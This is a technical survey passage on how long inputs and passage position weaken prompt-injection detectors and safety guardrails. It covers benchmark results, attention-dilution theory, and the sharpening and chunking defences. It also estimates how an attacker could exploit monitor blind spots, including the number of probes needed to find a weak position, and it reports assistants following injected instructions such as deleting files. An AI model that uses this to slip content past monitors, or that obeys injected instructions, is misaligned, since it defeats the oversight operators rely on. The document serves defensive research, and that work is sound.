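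The table gives the attack success rate for a plain form of injection and a more forceful one, averaged over the six collections. The last column shows the assistant's score, with no attack, on the task of finding the paragraph that matches a summary.

| Detector | Attack success, plain | Attack success, forceful | Score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 38% | 55% | 100% |
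| PromptGuard | 35% | 45% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 31% | 39% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 11% | under 1% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 8% | 2% | 8% |

PromptArmor, PromptGuard and PIGuard gave little protection. On government reports, the plain injection succeeded 86% of the time with no detector and 80% to 86% of the time with any of these three. GPT-OSS-Safeguard did much better, but 23% of these attacks still succeeded. It also had the highest recall in the longest inputs in Chen and colleagues' test.

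DataSentinel's low attack success rates are misleading because it also stopped most of the user's work. With no attack present, it cut the assistant's score from 100% to 8%.

The attack success rate also differs from the detector's miss rate, because an assistant may ignore an injection the detector misses. On research papers, the plain injection succeeded only 11% of the time with no detector, so a low success rate there is weak evidence of good detection.

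*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) directly measured misses and false alarms. It tested nine detectors on four tasks: reviewing papers, screening résumés, summarising emails and reviewing code. The documents ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the four tasks.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Injected documents missed |
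|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| PromptGuard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-based classifier | 0% | 100% |

Four of the detectors were useless on these documents because two flagged everything and two flagged nothing. DataSentinel flagged between 54% and 100% of the harmless documents, which fits its effect on the user's work in Wang and colleagues' test. PIShield raised no false alarms, but it missed 13% of the injections in code reviews and 85% of those in emails. With 100 documents per task, the margin of error on a single rate can reach about 10 percentage points, too small to explain differences this large.

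PromptGuard-2 flagged nearly all the injected documents here, but also many of the harmless ones. In Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues' tests on web pages, it flagged only about a fifth of the injected pages. The type of text, the threshold and the way each team handled long inputs could all contribute to the difference. An operator therefore needs to test a monitor on the kind of documents it will receive.

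These results show that many detectors work poorly on long documents, but they provide less evidence about why. Some of the classifiers may never have processed the part that contained the injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues also caution that their tests cannot separate the effect of dilution from that of position, so we don't know whether a detector would catch more of the same injections if they came at the beginning.

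## Why do position and length change what a model notices?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to move information between tokens. The arithmetic of attention is almost enough to explain dilution. Position effects depend more on how a model's layers are stacked and what it learned in training, and researchers disagree about whether training can remove them.

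### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, set out the calculation. From each token's list, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information that would be useful to the token, the key represents the kind of information the token has, and the value is the information itself. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens it can read. Each comparison gives a score, and the layer turns the scores into shares:

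share of token j = e^(score of token j) / (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens)

Here e is about 2.718. The shares add up to 1. The layer then averages the values, weighting each by its share, and adds the result to the reading token's own list. The layer does this many times in parallel with different learned weights, and each copy is called an attention head.

Most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. A guardrail gives its verdict after the last token of its input, so the target passage can affect the verdict only if information about it reaches the last token, either directly or through other tokens.

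### The arithmetic of dilution

Because the shares add up to 1, every token of filler takes some attention away from the target passage. Suppose an input has N tokens, m of them belong to the passage, and each of those scores d points higher than each token of filler. Only differences between scores matter, so a filler token counts as e^0 = 1 and a passage token as e^d. The passage's share of the attention is then:

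share = m·e^d / (m·e^d + N − m)

With an advantage of 3 points, a passage token gets about 20 times as much attention as a filler token. The table applies this to a 50-token passage. The last column shows the advantage needed to keep the passage's share at 69%.

| Input length in tokens | Share with d = 3 | d needed for a 69% share |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69% | 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 17% | 5.4 |
| 32,000 | 3% | 7.3 |

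The formula contains no term for position, so the passage has the same share wherever it appears in the input. If copies of the passage fill the whole input, m equals N and the share is 1 at any length, so Chen and colleagues could use repeated passages as a control for dilution.

A passage needs about 2.3 more points of advantage in its attention score to keep the same share of attention each time the input becomes ten times longer. Bansal and colleagues prove that the advantage needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that ordinary training may not produce that advantage when the relevant facts are scattered thinly through filler.

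Tokens in real filler don't all have the same score. Bansal and colleagues also prove a bound for this case: if k other tokens score within Δ points of the target token, the target's share is at most 1 / (1 + k·e^(−Δ)). A hundred tokens with the same score as the target would cut its share to less than 1%, whereas a hundred tokens scoring 10 points lower would hardly reduce it. This fits the mathematics tests described earlier, in which unrelated prose did much less harm than similar unsolved problems. For a monitor, the closest equivalent to those problems is harmless text that resembles an attack, such as forum comments telling other users what to type.

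Bansal and colleagues also asked Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to find a one-line bug in a growing body of code, or one error in a growing bank log. Chain-of-thought reasoning improved accuracy on short inputs but made little difference on the longest ones. The model generates each reasoning token using the same attention over the input, so reasoning can't recover the target unless at least one token gives it a substantial share of its attention. If that happens, the model can copy the relevant sentence into its reasoning, which puts a second copy near the end of the context. Larger models may give the target enough attention more often, which would help explain why Li and colleagues found reasoning models almost immune to position effects.

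### Dilution with position held constant

An experiment on document search comes close to isolating dilution. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the one document in a collection that answers a question. They trained it on collections of 256 short documents and tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000. The model restarted its position numbering at each document and processed each one without access to the others, so every document was equally far from the question in the model's calculations.

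The model named the right document 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000. At the layer where it began to settle on an answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1%. The total output shrank by only about a third, so information from the wrong documents had largely replaced information from the right one.

Some heads could still pick out the right document after the model as a whole had begun to fail. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, but the model answered only 19% correctly. With 10,000 documents, the figure for the heads fell to 8%.

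Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied all the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. This widens the gap between high and low scores as the input grows, as the formula requires. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%, close to the 20% of a conventional search model. This is good evidence that dilution caused much of the failure, but the right document still received only about 2% of the attention. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single factor doesn't suit every head, which may be one reason the share stayed so low.

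Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger commercial model, also did much worse on the same search task, falling from 95.0% to 16.2%. It used its normal position numbering, so position may have contributed to that drop.

### Why the two ends have an advantage

The causal mask, the rule that a token can read only itself and earlier tokens, favours the beginning of the input. We can see this in an example with three tokens and two layers, where each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can read.

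After the first layer, token 1 contains only its own information, token 2 contains half of its own and half of token 1's, and token 3 contains a third from each of the three tokens. In the second layer, token 3 averages these three mixtures. Token 1 supplies 61% of the result because its information is in all three mixtures, while token 3's is in only one. Neither layer gave token 1 extra weight.

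Residual connections counteract this effect. Each layer adds the attention result to a token's existing list instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps some of its own information at every layer. The second row of the table assumes that each layer gives equal weight to the old list and the attention result.

| | Influence of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
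| Attention and residual connection | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The middle token now has the least influence. This tiny network is untrained, and its only information about position is the order imposed by the mask, yet it produces a U-shaped curve.

Most models also have a position encoding, which changes the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. Encodings that give nearby tokens higher scores add to the advantage of text at the end of the input.

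The causal mask affects guardrails built on ordinary language models. BERT-style classifiers don't have this mask, so each token can attend to the tokens both before and after it. The argument about early tokens therefore doesn't apply to them, but the dilution formula does.

### The theory for an untrained network

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to deep networks and long inputs. Chowdhury starts with a network that has random weights. Its queries and keys are unrelated, so all scores are close to zero and attention is nearly uniform, as in the example. Chowdhury leaves out the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, since they don't move information between positions.

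Let x be a token's position, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, and H the number of layers. With attention alone, the token's influence on the final output is:

influence(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, every position has an influence of 1. With two layers, the influence is 4.6 at 1% of the way through the input, 0.7 in the middle and zero at the end. Each further layer concentrates more of the influence at the beginning.

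Residual connections add a spike at the last token. If each layer gives attention a weight of α and the old list a weight of 1 − α, the size of the spike after H layers is (1 − α)^H. In a network with 24 layers, the spike is 8% of all influence when α is 0.1, but less than one ten-millionth when α is 0.5. The last token therefore has a strong advantage only if each layer makes small changes to the lists.

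Chowdhury compared the theory with an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, by measuring how strongly the output responded to small changes at each of 2,048 positions. The predicted and measured curves had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the position encoding hardly changed the curve. This encoding rotates queries and keys, which were random lists of numbers because the model was untrained, and rotating them only produces other random lists.

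### The theory for trained networks

Training changes both the attention scores and the balance between attention and residual connections. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) therefore measure that balance at each layer of a trained model. They represent each layer as a weighted mixture of two operations: keeping each token's current list of numbers, and replacing it with an attention-weighted average. They then multiply the layers together to find how much each input token influences the last token.

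Their proofs assume that later tokens attend, on average, to later positions in the text. Violations of this assumption were rare and very small in the trained models they checked. They prove that, under this assumption, the causal mask shifts influence towards the beginning of the text with each additional layer, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end.

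The predictions were fairly accurate for ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, each tested on three collections of text. On average, the predicted influence would have to move by 9% of the input's length to match the measured curve, compared with 62% for a theory without residual connections and 60% for one that gave attention and residual connections equal weight. Herasimchyk and colleagues also made attention 20% stronger or weaker in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether influence at each end would rise or fall, although the changes were generally smaller than predicted. Most of this evidence comes from inputs of only 256 tokens, with a further check at 2,048.

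The curve seems to depend more on the model than on the text. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured four trained models on eight texts and on a text with its words in random order. Each layer's curve was almost identical from text to text, with correlations above 0.99. The advantage of recent words grew from layer to layer, while the advantage of early words was weak and faded. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because the model ultimately uses only the last token's list to predict the next word. The windows were only ten words long, but the middle was more clearly disadvantaged in a further test with 50 words.

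### Is a weak middle inevitable?

Chowdhury concludes that the weak middle is "a structural inevitability" of deep models of this kind. In Qwen2-0.5B, the gap between the most and least influential positions widened during training, from about 100:1 to about 1,000:1. Chowdhury explains that middle positions have little effect on the output, so they produce weak training signals, which makes it hard for the model to learn to use them.

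But the paper also says that the bias is not insurmountable and that its measure of influence does not directly measure retrieval. Its evidence on trained models comes only from Qwen2-0.5B and two sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Calling the bias "inevitable" is fair for the untrained network but too strong for what a trained model can do.

Even the general forces don't guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example with a causal mask and residual connections that meets their assumption about attention. In it, the first token has 2% of the influence, the middle token 84% and the last 14%.

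A model can be influenced more by some positions than others and still answer almost equally well wherever the answer sits. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured a U-shaped influence curve in the base version of Qwen3-8B, yet moving the answer changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only about 4 points in the earlier question-answering tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the inputs differed in length and the models may have differed in their later training. The results probably differ because the influence curves are averages over ordinary text, where the next word depends heavily on the words just before it. When a question asks for a particular fact, the tokens that contain it can get much higher scores. In the dilution formula, a 50-token passage whose tokens score 10 points higher than the rest gets 97% of the attention even in an input of 32,000 tokens, which is enough to outweigh a modest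 preference for the ends.

Guardrails provide further evidence that architecture alone doesn't determine how sensitive a model is to position. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, built on Qwen3-8B, was among the most sensitive, while PolyGuard-7B, built on the similar Qwen2.5-7B, was among the least. All of these models have causal masks and residual connections, so the differences must come largely from training and the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that guardrails use the markers around a user's message to locate instructions, which would favour the start and end of the message, but rely mainly on the start of a chatbot's reply. They didn't test this, but it would explain why position affected prompts and responses differently.

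*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by an automated research system, found a similar contrast between two models derived from Llama 2. The experiment used attention to move the most relevant documents to the end of the input, with and without a correction for position. The correction raised one model's accuracy by 8.7 points but did not raise the other's. The models differed in their later training and in how their position encodings had been changed.

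Developers can also train a model directly to use its context better. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that a modified training method raised the share of attention on the content of the context from 13.5% to 41.4%. Developers therefore have to measure how much of the bias remains in each monitor.

### What happens inside six guardrails

These theories concern language models in general, but Chen and colleagues looked for dilution in six guardrails. They measured the share of attention from the last token of the input to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, that share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guardrail, while the filler's share rose.

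The fall is much smaller than the simple formula gives for a passage with a 3-point advantage. Some heads probably give harmful text a much larger advantage, so they lose less of their attention to filler. The measurements support this, since in each guardrail the 5% of heads with the most attention on the passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received.

A guardrail's verdict depends on whether its score for "unsafe" is higher than its score for "safe". The margin, meaning the unsafe score minus the safe score, shrank in all six guardrails as the input grew. In several it often fell below zero, which changes the verdict to "safe". When copies of the harmful passage filled the input, the passage's share of attention was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the margin was stable or slightly larger in most guardrails.

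Across the 48 combinations of guardrail and length, less attention was associated with a smaller margin, and a smaller margin was associated with lower recall. These relationships remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.83. A common cause could still explain them, so the team also intervened in the guardrails directly, using inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words.

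The masking experiment controlled which tokens the guardrails could read. Recall was 47.8% with the whole input visible and rose to 70.2% when the guardrails could read only the harmful passage and their own standard instructions. When they could read an equal amount of random filler instead of the passage, they flagged 24.0% of the inputs. Shortening the text therefore improved recall only when the passage remained visible. The 24.0% figure also suggests that some of the original 47.8% was not real detection, since the guardrails flagged those inputs without seeing anything harmful.

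In the amplification experiment, Chen and colleagues left all the text visible. They selected the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage over the filler, and multiplied the attention those heads gave to the passage. Recall rose by 1.5 points when they doubled that attention, 3.8 when they quadrupled it and 6.4 when they multiplied it by eight. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads changed recall by at most 0.3 points.

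The selected heads therefore do affect the verdict. But the largest gain was less than a third of the 22 points gained by hiding the filler, so weak attention in these heads at the last token is only part of the problem. Filler can also alter information from the passage earlier, as that information moves through other tokens and layers.

### Sharpening selected heads

Amplification can't serve as a defence, because the operator would have to know where the harmful passage is. Attention-head sharpening works without knowing the location. It divides all the scores in the selected heads by a number below 1, called the temperature, before the layer turns them into shares. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every difference between scores, so in the dilution formula an advantage of 3 becomes 6, and the share of a 50-token passage in a 32,000-token input rises from 3% to 39%.

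Sharpening helps only if the harmful passage already has higher scores than the filler. Chen and colleagues found that the passage did have higher scores in the selected heads, at every length they tested. Most of these heads exist in the underlying language model before safety training, and the training strengthens their focus on harmful text. Sharpening can also increase attention to harmless text with high scores.

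On five sets of long inputs, sharpening improved the six guardrails' results by an average of 12.6 points. The measure was recall on two sets that contained only attacks. On the other three it was F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The guardrails that were weakest at the start generally gained most:

| Guardrail | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 28.1 |
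| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 26.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 1.3 |

The average false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 22% on the main test but fell on both sets of long chatbot replies, from 26% to 20% and from 25% to 16%. The guardrail first reads the input normally and reads it again with sharpening only if the first verdict is "safe", so it processed about 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as in a single reading.

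Sharpening restored only part of the performance that the guardrails lost on the longest inputs. Without it, their average F1 score fell from 83% at 256 words to 40% at 32,768. The best single setting raised that 40% to 56%. An operator also needs access to the guardrail's weights, both to find the right heads and to change their scores, so sharpening can't be used on a monitor that another company runs behind an interface.

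## Can the author of untrusted content benefit from these misses?

Whether a monitor's weak position helps anyone depends on who decides where the target passage goes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags 85% of target passages at the beginning of a forum page, 60% in the middle and 80% at the end. An abusive comment lands wherever the discussion happens to have got to. If such comments are equally common in all three places, the monitor flags 75% of them, the average of the three figures. Otherwise each figure needs a weight:

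expected recall = q₁R₁ + q₂R₂ + q₃R₃

Here R is the recall at a position and q is the share of harmful passages that appear there. An author who knows the weakest position and can use it faces the worst-position recall of only 60%. An author who can choose the position but has to guess which is weakest does no better, on average, than chance.

Many authors can put their text in only some positions. Someone who comments on a forum can't change what other people write before or after, while the site's operator controls the whole page, including its length. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive and confirmed 12,075 prompt injections. Site operators had written 81% of them. Another 18% were in material that other people had placed on a site, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and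 similar posts.

For the guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested, position matters less than input length. Lengthening the input from 256 to 32,768 words raised the chance of a miss from 24% to 75%. By the earlier estimate, an author of untrusted content who also knew the weak position would raise it from 75% to 82%.

### What the author would need to find out

To benefit from text that a monitor never reads, an author would have to know the monitor's input limit and how the operator cuts or divides longer inputs. Developers often publish the limit, but the operator chooses the rule for longer inputs, and outsiders may not know it. The operator can also randomly vary which parts the monitor reads, which makes knowing the rule less useful.

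A position effect is harder to discover because it shows up only in the monitor's verdicts. An attacker would need about 80 attempts at each position to distinguish 60% recall from 80% recall with reasonable confidence. On a live system, about 112 of those 160 attempts would set off an alarm. The operator loses this protection by using an openly available guardrail, because anyone can test a copy privately.

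The outcome seems hard to predict without such tests. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, asked GPT-5.4 to pick where an assistant would be most likely to follow an injected instruction. In one group of tasks, its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a fixed ranking based on earlier test results. GPT-5.4 did better than the ranking in some other tests, but not consistently. Results from one assistant are also an unreliable guide to another, since the team found different patterns in different models. The author of a public web page usually doesn't know which assistant or monitor will read it.

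### The assistant also has to act

A prompt injection that gets past the monitor must still influence the assistant to do harm. The assistant is also a language model reading the same long page, so it may overlook the same passage. This is the strongest reason to doubt that an author gains much by placing an injection where the monitor is likely to miss it. Guo and colleagues found that when GPT-4o read an injected instruction and the attack failed, it had ignored the instruction in 81% of cases and explicitly refused it in fewer than 1%.

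The risk at position p combines the two steps:

risk(p) = (1 − R(p)) × A(p)

R(p) is the monitor's recall at that position, and A(p) is the chance that the assistant acts on the instruction. The table uses the monitor from the start of this section and adds invented figures for an assistant.

| Position | Monitor misses (invented) | Assistant acts (invented) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 15% | 20% | 3.0% |
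| Middle | 40% | 10% | 4.0% |
| End | 20% | 18% | 3.6% |

The monitor misses twice as many passages in the middle as at the end, but the risk is only 0.4 percentage points higher. An author who knew every figure in the table would succeed 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for one who chose a position at random.

Text that is harmful in itself, such as a threat or instructions for making a weapon, can cause harm without an assistant acting on it, so A(p) is 1 and the risk is the monitor's miss rate. In the example, choosing the position would raise an author's success rate from 25% to 40%.

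Multiplying the two figures assumes that the assistant is as likely to act on passages the monitor misses as on those it flags, which may be wrong. If the assistant acts only on conspicuous instructions and the monitor flags all of these, the true risk in the middle is zero. If the monitor misses every instruction that the assistant would act on, the risk is 10%. An operator can avoid the assumption by running both on the same inputs and counting how often the monitor misses an instruction that the assistant carries out.

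### How position affects assistants

Guo and colleagues gave assistants 30 multi-step tasks involving code, workplace software, or services such as email and banking. They put the same injected instruction at the beginning, middle or end of a file, message or page, and counted only the runs in which the assistant had read it. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested an injection at the same three positions in their four long-document tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The table shows how often the injections succeeded.

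| Task | Assistant | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workplace software | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Email, banking and similar | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Paper review | Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 85% | 87% |

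These assistants were generally more likely to follow text that came later in the input, and there is little sign that they followed text in the middle least often. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) had already found that injected text had the greatest effect on the less robust models of its time when it came at the end. Many of the differences in the table are small. Llama's rates come from 100 documents per task, so the 9-point spread in email summaries could be due to chance, but the gap of more than 30 points in code review could not.

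Other factors had larger effects than position. In the coding tasks, the same injected wording succeeded 67% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.6% against GPT-5.6 and never against Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 was 2.6 times as likely to follow the instruction in one group of project files as in another. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all the successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick on one test site came from a single section of the page. That section's purpose may have mattered more than its position.

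Wording also mattered a great deal. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write injections and tested them on GPT-5.4 in 30 new cases. A third succeeded, while three standard texts in the same positions never did. A low success rate with one fixed text therefore doesn't prove that an assistant is safe.

GPT-5.6 almost never followed the instructions in Guo and colleagues' tests, but Liu, Jia and colleagues' strongest simple attack succeeded against it 61% of the time, averaged over their four tasks. Without an injection, the attacker's preferred outcome occurred 8% of the time. The tasks probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Most of Guo and colleagues' instructions were to take a separate and often plainly harmful action, such as deleting files, whereas most of Liu, Jia and colleagues' were to give a different answer in work the assistant was already doing, such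 as a higher rating for a paper.

### When the two weaknesses coincide

An instruction in the middle of a long input is more likely to get past the monitor, but the assistant may be less likely to act on it, so the two effects can partly cancel out. Going by Chen and colleagues' figures for 32,768 words, guardrails miss about 82% of passages in the middle and 65% at the ends, a ratio of 1.26. The effects would cancel out fully if the assistant were 1.26 times as likely to act on an instruction at the end as in the middle. In the table above, that ratio is 1.17 for coding, 1.28 for email and banking, and 1.73 for workplace software, but only 1.02 for code review. These figures suggest that the two effects are similar in size, but they come from different tests and input lengths, so they can't be used to identify the riskiest position.

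The assistant's own misses are less likely to cancel out an attacker's gain when the monitor is a much smaller model than the assistant, because an input long enough to weaken the monitor may cause the assistant no trouble. Even a small assistant can be less affected by dilution than a monitor is. When Liu, Jia and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B only a paper's abstract, it followed the injected instruction 92% of the time, compared with 98% when they gave it the full paper. For a version of the same model trained to resist injections, using the full paper raised the rate from zero to 78%, which made the assistant itself less safe regardless of the monitor.

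Longer inputs do not always help the author, though. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 followed the injected instruction in 24% of runs when it had one coding task and in 11% when it had four or five. Very long inputs can also stop an assistant from working. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing real injections. About 26% of the runs on raw pages ended in errors, mostly because the input exceeded the model's limit, compared with 0.7% of the runs on plain text.

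A monitor that reads only part of the input has a weakness that the assistant doesn't share. Its recall is zero at any position it doesn't read, so the risk there equals A(p). If the monitor in the invented example read only the beginning, the risk would rise to 10% in the middle and 18% at the end. The end would become the most dangerous position, even though the monitor was fairly good there when it read everything.

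The assistant's and the monitor's weaknesses can also fall in different places when the assistant reads a page in pieces. An instruction from the middle of the page may then be at the end of a short piece, with little filler around it. If that raised the assistant's chance of acting on the instruction from 10% to 20%, while the monitor still judged the whole page at once, the risk from instructions in the middle would double from 4% to 8%.

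Training can make a monitor worse at detecting injections in some positions. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) trained detectors on injections placed only at the beginning, only in the middle or only at the end. The detectors did well at the position they were trained on and much worse at the others, although those trained on the middle generalised better. But the accuracy of the detector in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) differed by less than half a percentage point between the three positions, so an author would gain almost nothing by choosing where to put an injection.

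A monitor can also be designed to read the text that most influenced the assistant's action, as Wang and colleagues' monitor does. Such a monitor may never see an instruction that the assistant overlooked, but that instruction does no harm.

### Evidence from the web

Experiments show that monitors miss more harmful content in long inputs and that the content's position affects both monitors and assistants. But three 2026 reports on real prompt injections describe no case of anyone deliberately exploiting this.

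Khodayari and colleagues combined the web archive with two other sources and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 87% were invisible to human visitors, and roughly half were in the headers that a server sends with a page, which browsers don't display. The people who wrote these injections chose places where machines would read them without visitors seeing them. The search looked for known phrases throughout each page, so surrounding an injection with filler would not have hidden it, but unusual wording could have.

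*AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports Google's search of the same kind of archive. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most of what Google found was unsophisticated. One site used length against AI systems by directing them to a page of text that never finished loading. Google interprets this as an attempt to waste the systems' resources, which is different from hiding a passage from a monitor.

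The closest case is in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A page advertising a scam product contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some of the hidden text appeared only after a delay, so a scan would miss it when the page first loaded. This exploits a difference in when a security scan and an assistant read the page, rather than where the text sits in a long input. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an advertisement checker in real use.

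It would be hard to tell whether someone had positioned an injection to avoid a monitor. An injection in the middle of a long page looks the same whether its author put it there for that reason or another.

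## Does cutting the input into chunks restore detection?

An operator can cut a long input into chunks so that the monitor reads only short texts. As in the browser defence described earlier, the monitor classifies each chunk separately, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole input.

Splitting the forum page into 512-token chunks produces 64 separate texts, and the target passage makes up almost 10% of the chunk that contains it. If each token of the passage has the 3-point advantage from the earlier attention example, the passage's share of attention rises from 3% to 68%, because the chunk contains only 462 tokens of filler.

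Chunking also removes position effects across the document, because the monitor receives the fortieth chunk in the same form as the first. A passage still has a position within its chunk, but the earlier tests showed that position matters much less in short texts. A chunk boundary can split a passage in two, which overlapping windows are meant to prevent.

### Results with chunks of 64 to 512 words

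Chen and colleagues tried four chunk sizes on six guardrails. They scored the results with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both are high. The table shows the average for the six guardrails, in percent, by input length.

| What the guardrail reads | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
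|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 82.7 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 40.2 |
| 64-word chunks | 81.5 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| 128-word chunks | 81.9 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 77.4 |
| 256-word chunks | 81.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| 512-word chunks | 81.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

On 32,768-word inputs, chunking raised F1 from 40 to about 78. On 256-word inputs, reading the whole input scored about one point higher than chunking. Cutting can't explain all of that one-point gap, because a 256-word input fits in a single chunk at the two larger chunk sizes.

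The four chunk sizes have nearly the same F1 on the longest inputs, but they differ greatly in how they balance recall against false alarms. The recall figures for chunks in the next table are estimates calculated from F1, the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful inputs in the test (58%).

| What the guardrail reads (32,768 words) | Number of chunks | False-alarm rate | Recall (approximate) |
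|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1 | 16% | 29% |
| 512-word chunks | 64 | 35% | 79% |
| 256-word chunks | 128 | 45% | 85% |
| 128-word chunks | 256 | 58% | 90% |
| 64-word chunks | 512 | 75% | 95% |

With 64-word chunks, the guardrails flagged three quarters of the harmless inputs. F1 barely reflects this because more than half of the test inputs were harmful, so most flags were still correct. Harmful inputs are much rarer in real traffic. If 100 pages out of 100,000 contained an injection, a monitor with the detection and false-positive rates for 256-word chunks would catch 85 of them and block about 45,000 harmless pages. If it read each page whole, it would catch 29 and block about 16,000 harmless pages. In both cases, fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct.

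These false-alarm rates are probably higher than an operator would see on ordinary pages, because each harmless input contained a passage from a safety test, and some of those tests use harmless requests that look dangerous. Guardrails had already screened the filler, however, which lowers the rates.

Chunking also helped with other kinds of filler. Average F1 over all lengths rose from 47 to 71 with chatbot conversations, from 68 to 80 with computer code, and from 57 to 74 with Chinese Wikipedia articles.

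### Choosing the chunk size by length

Because the best chunk size varied with the length of the input, Chen and colleagues built a routing table for each guardrail. Each table has 16 entries, one for each combination of eight lengths and two types of text (prompts and responses). Each entry holds whichever of the four chunk sizes or no chunking had the highest F1 on a development set.

As with attention-head sharpening, the guardrail first reads the whole input normally. If it judges the input safe, the system looks up the entry for that length and type, and the guardrail then reads the chunks.

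This procedure raised scores by an average of 22 points across the five sets of long inputs also used to test sharpening. Most of the gain came from the weaker guardrails.

| Guardrail | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 40.0 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 26.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 1.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | −0.1 |

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard already handled most long inputs well, so chunking had little detection to restore. An operator should measure how much detection a monitor loses on long inputs before adding chunking.

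The average gain somewhat overstates the benefit. Two of the test sets contained only attacks, so false alarms couldn't lower the score on them, and one of these sets accounts for about 18 of the 22.7 points that YuFeng-XGuard gained. When YuFeng-XGuard was given the inputs in that set whole, 88% of its outputs were unreadable, so chunking mainly fixed a formatting problem there. On the main test, which included harmless inputs, chunking raised the average false-alarm rate from 17% to 29%.

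The routing table adds little. One fixed setting for all lengths raised the average score from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full procedure raised it to 83.6. An operator could start with a fixed chunk size and lose only 1.4 points on average.

The full procedure processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading for 256-word inputs and 2.9 times as many for 32,768-word inputs, while attention-head sharpening never needed more than 1.8 times as many. Reading the input twice, once whole and once in chunks, accounts for a factor of 2. The rest probably comes from the guardrail's instructions, which the system must repeat with every chunk. An operator who runs only the chunked reading saves about a third of the tokens on the longest inputs.

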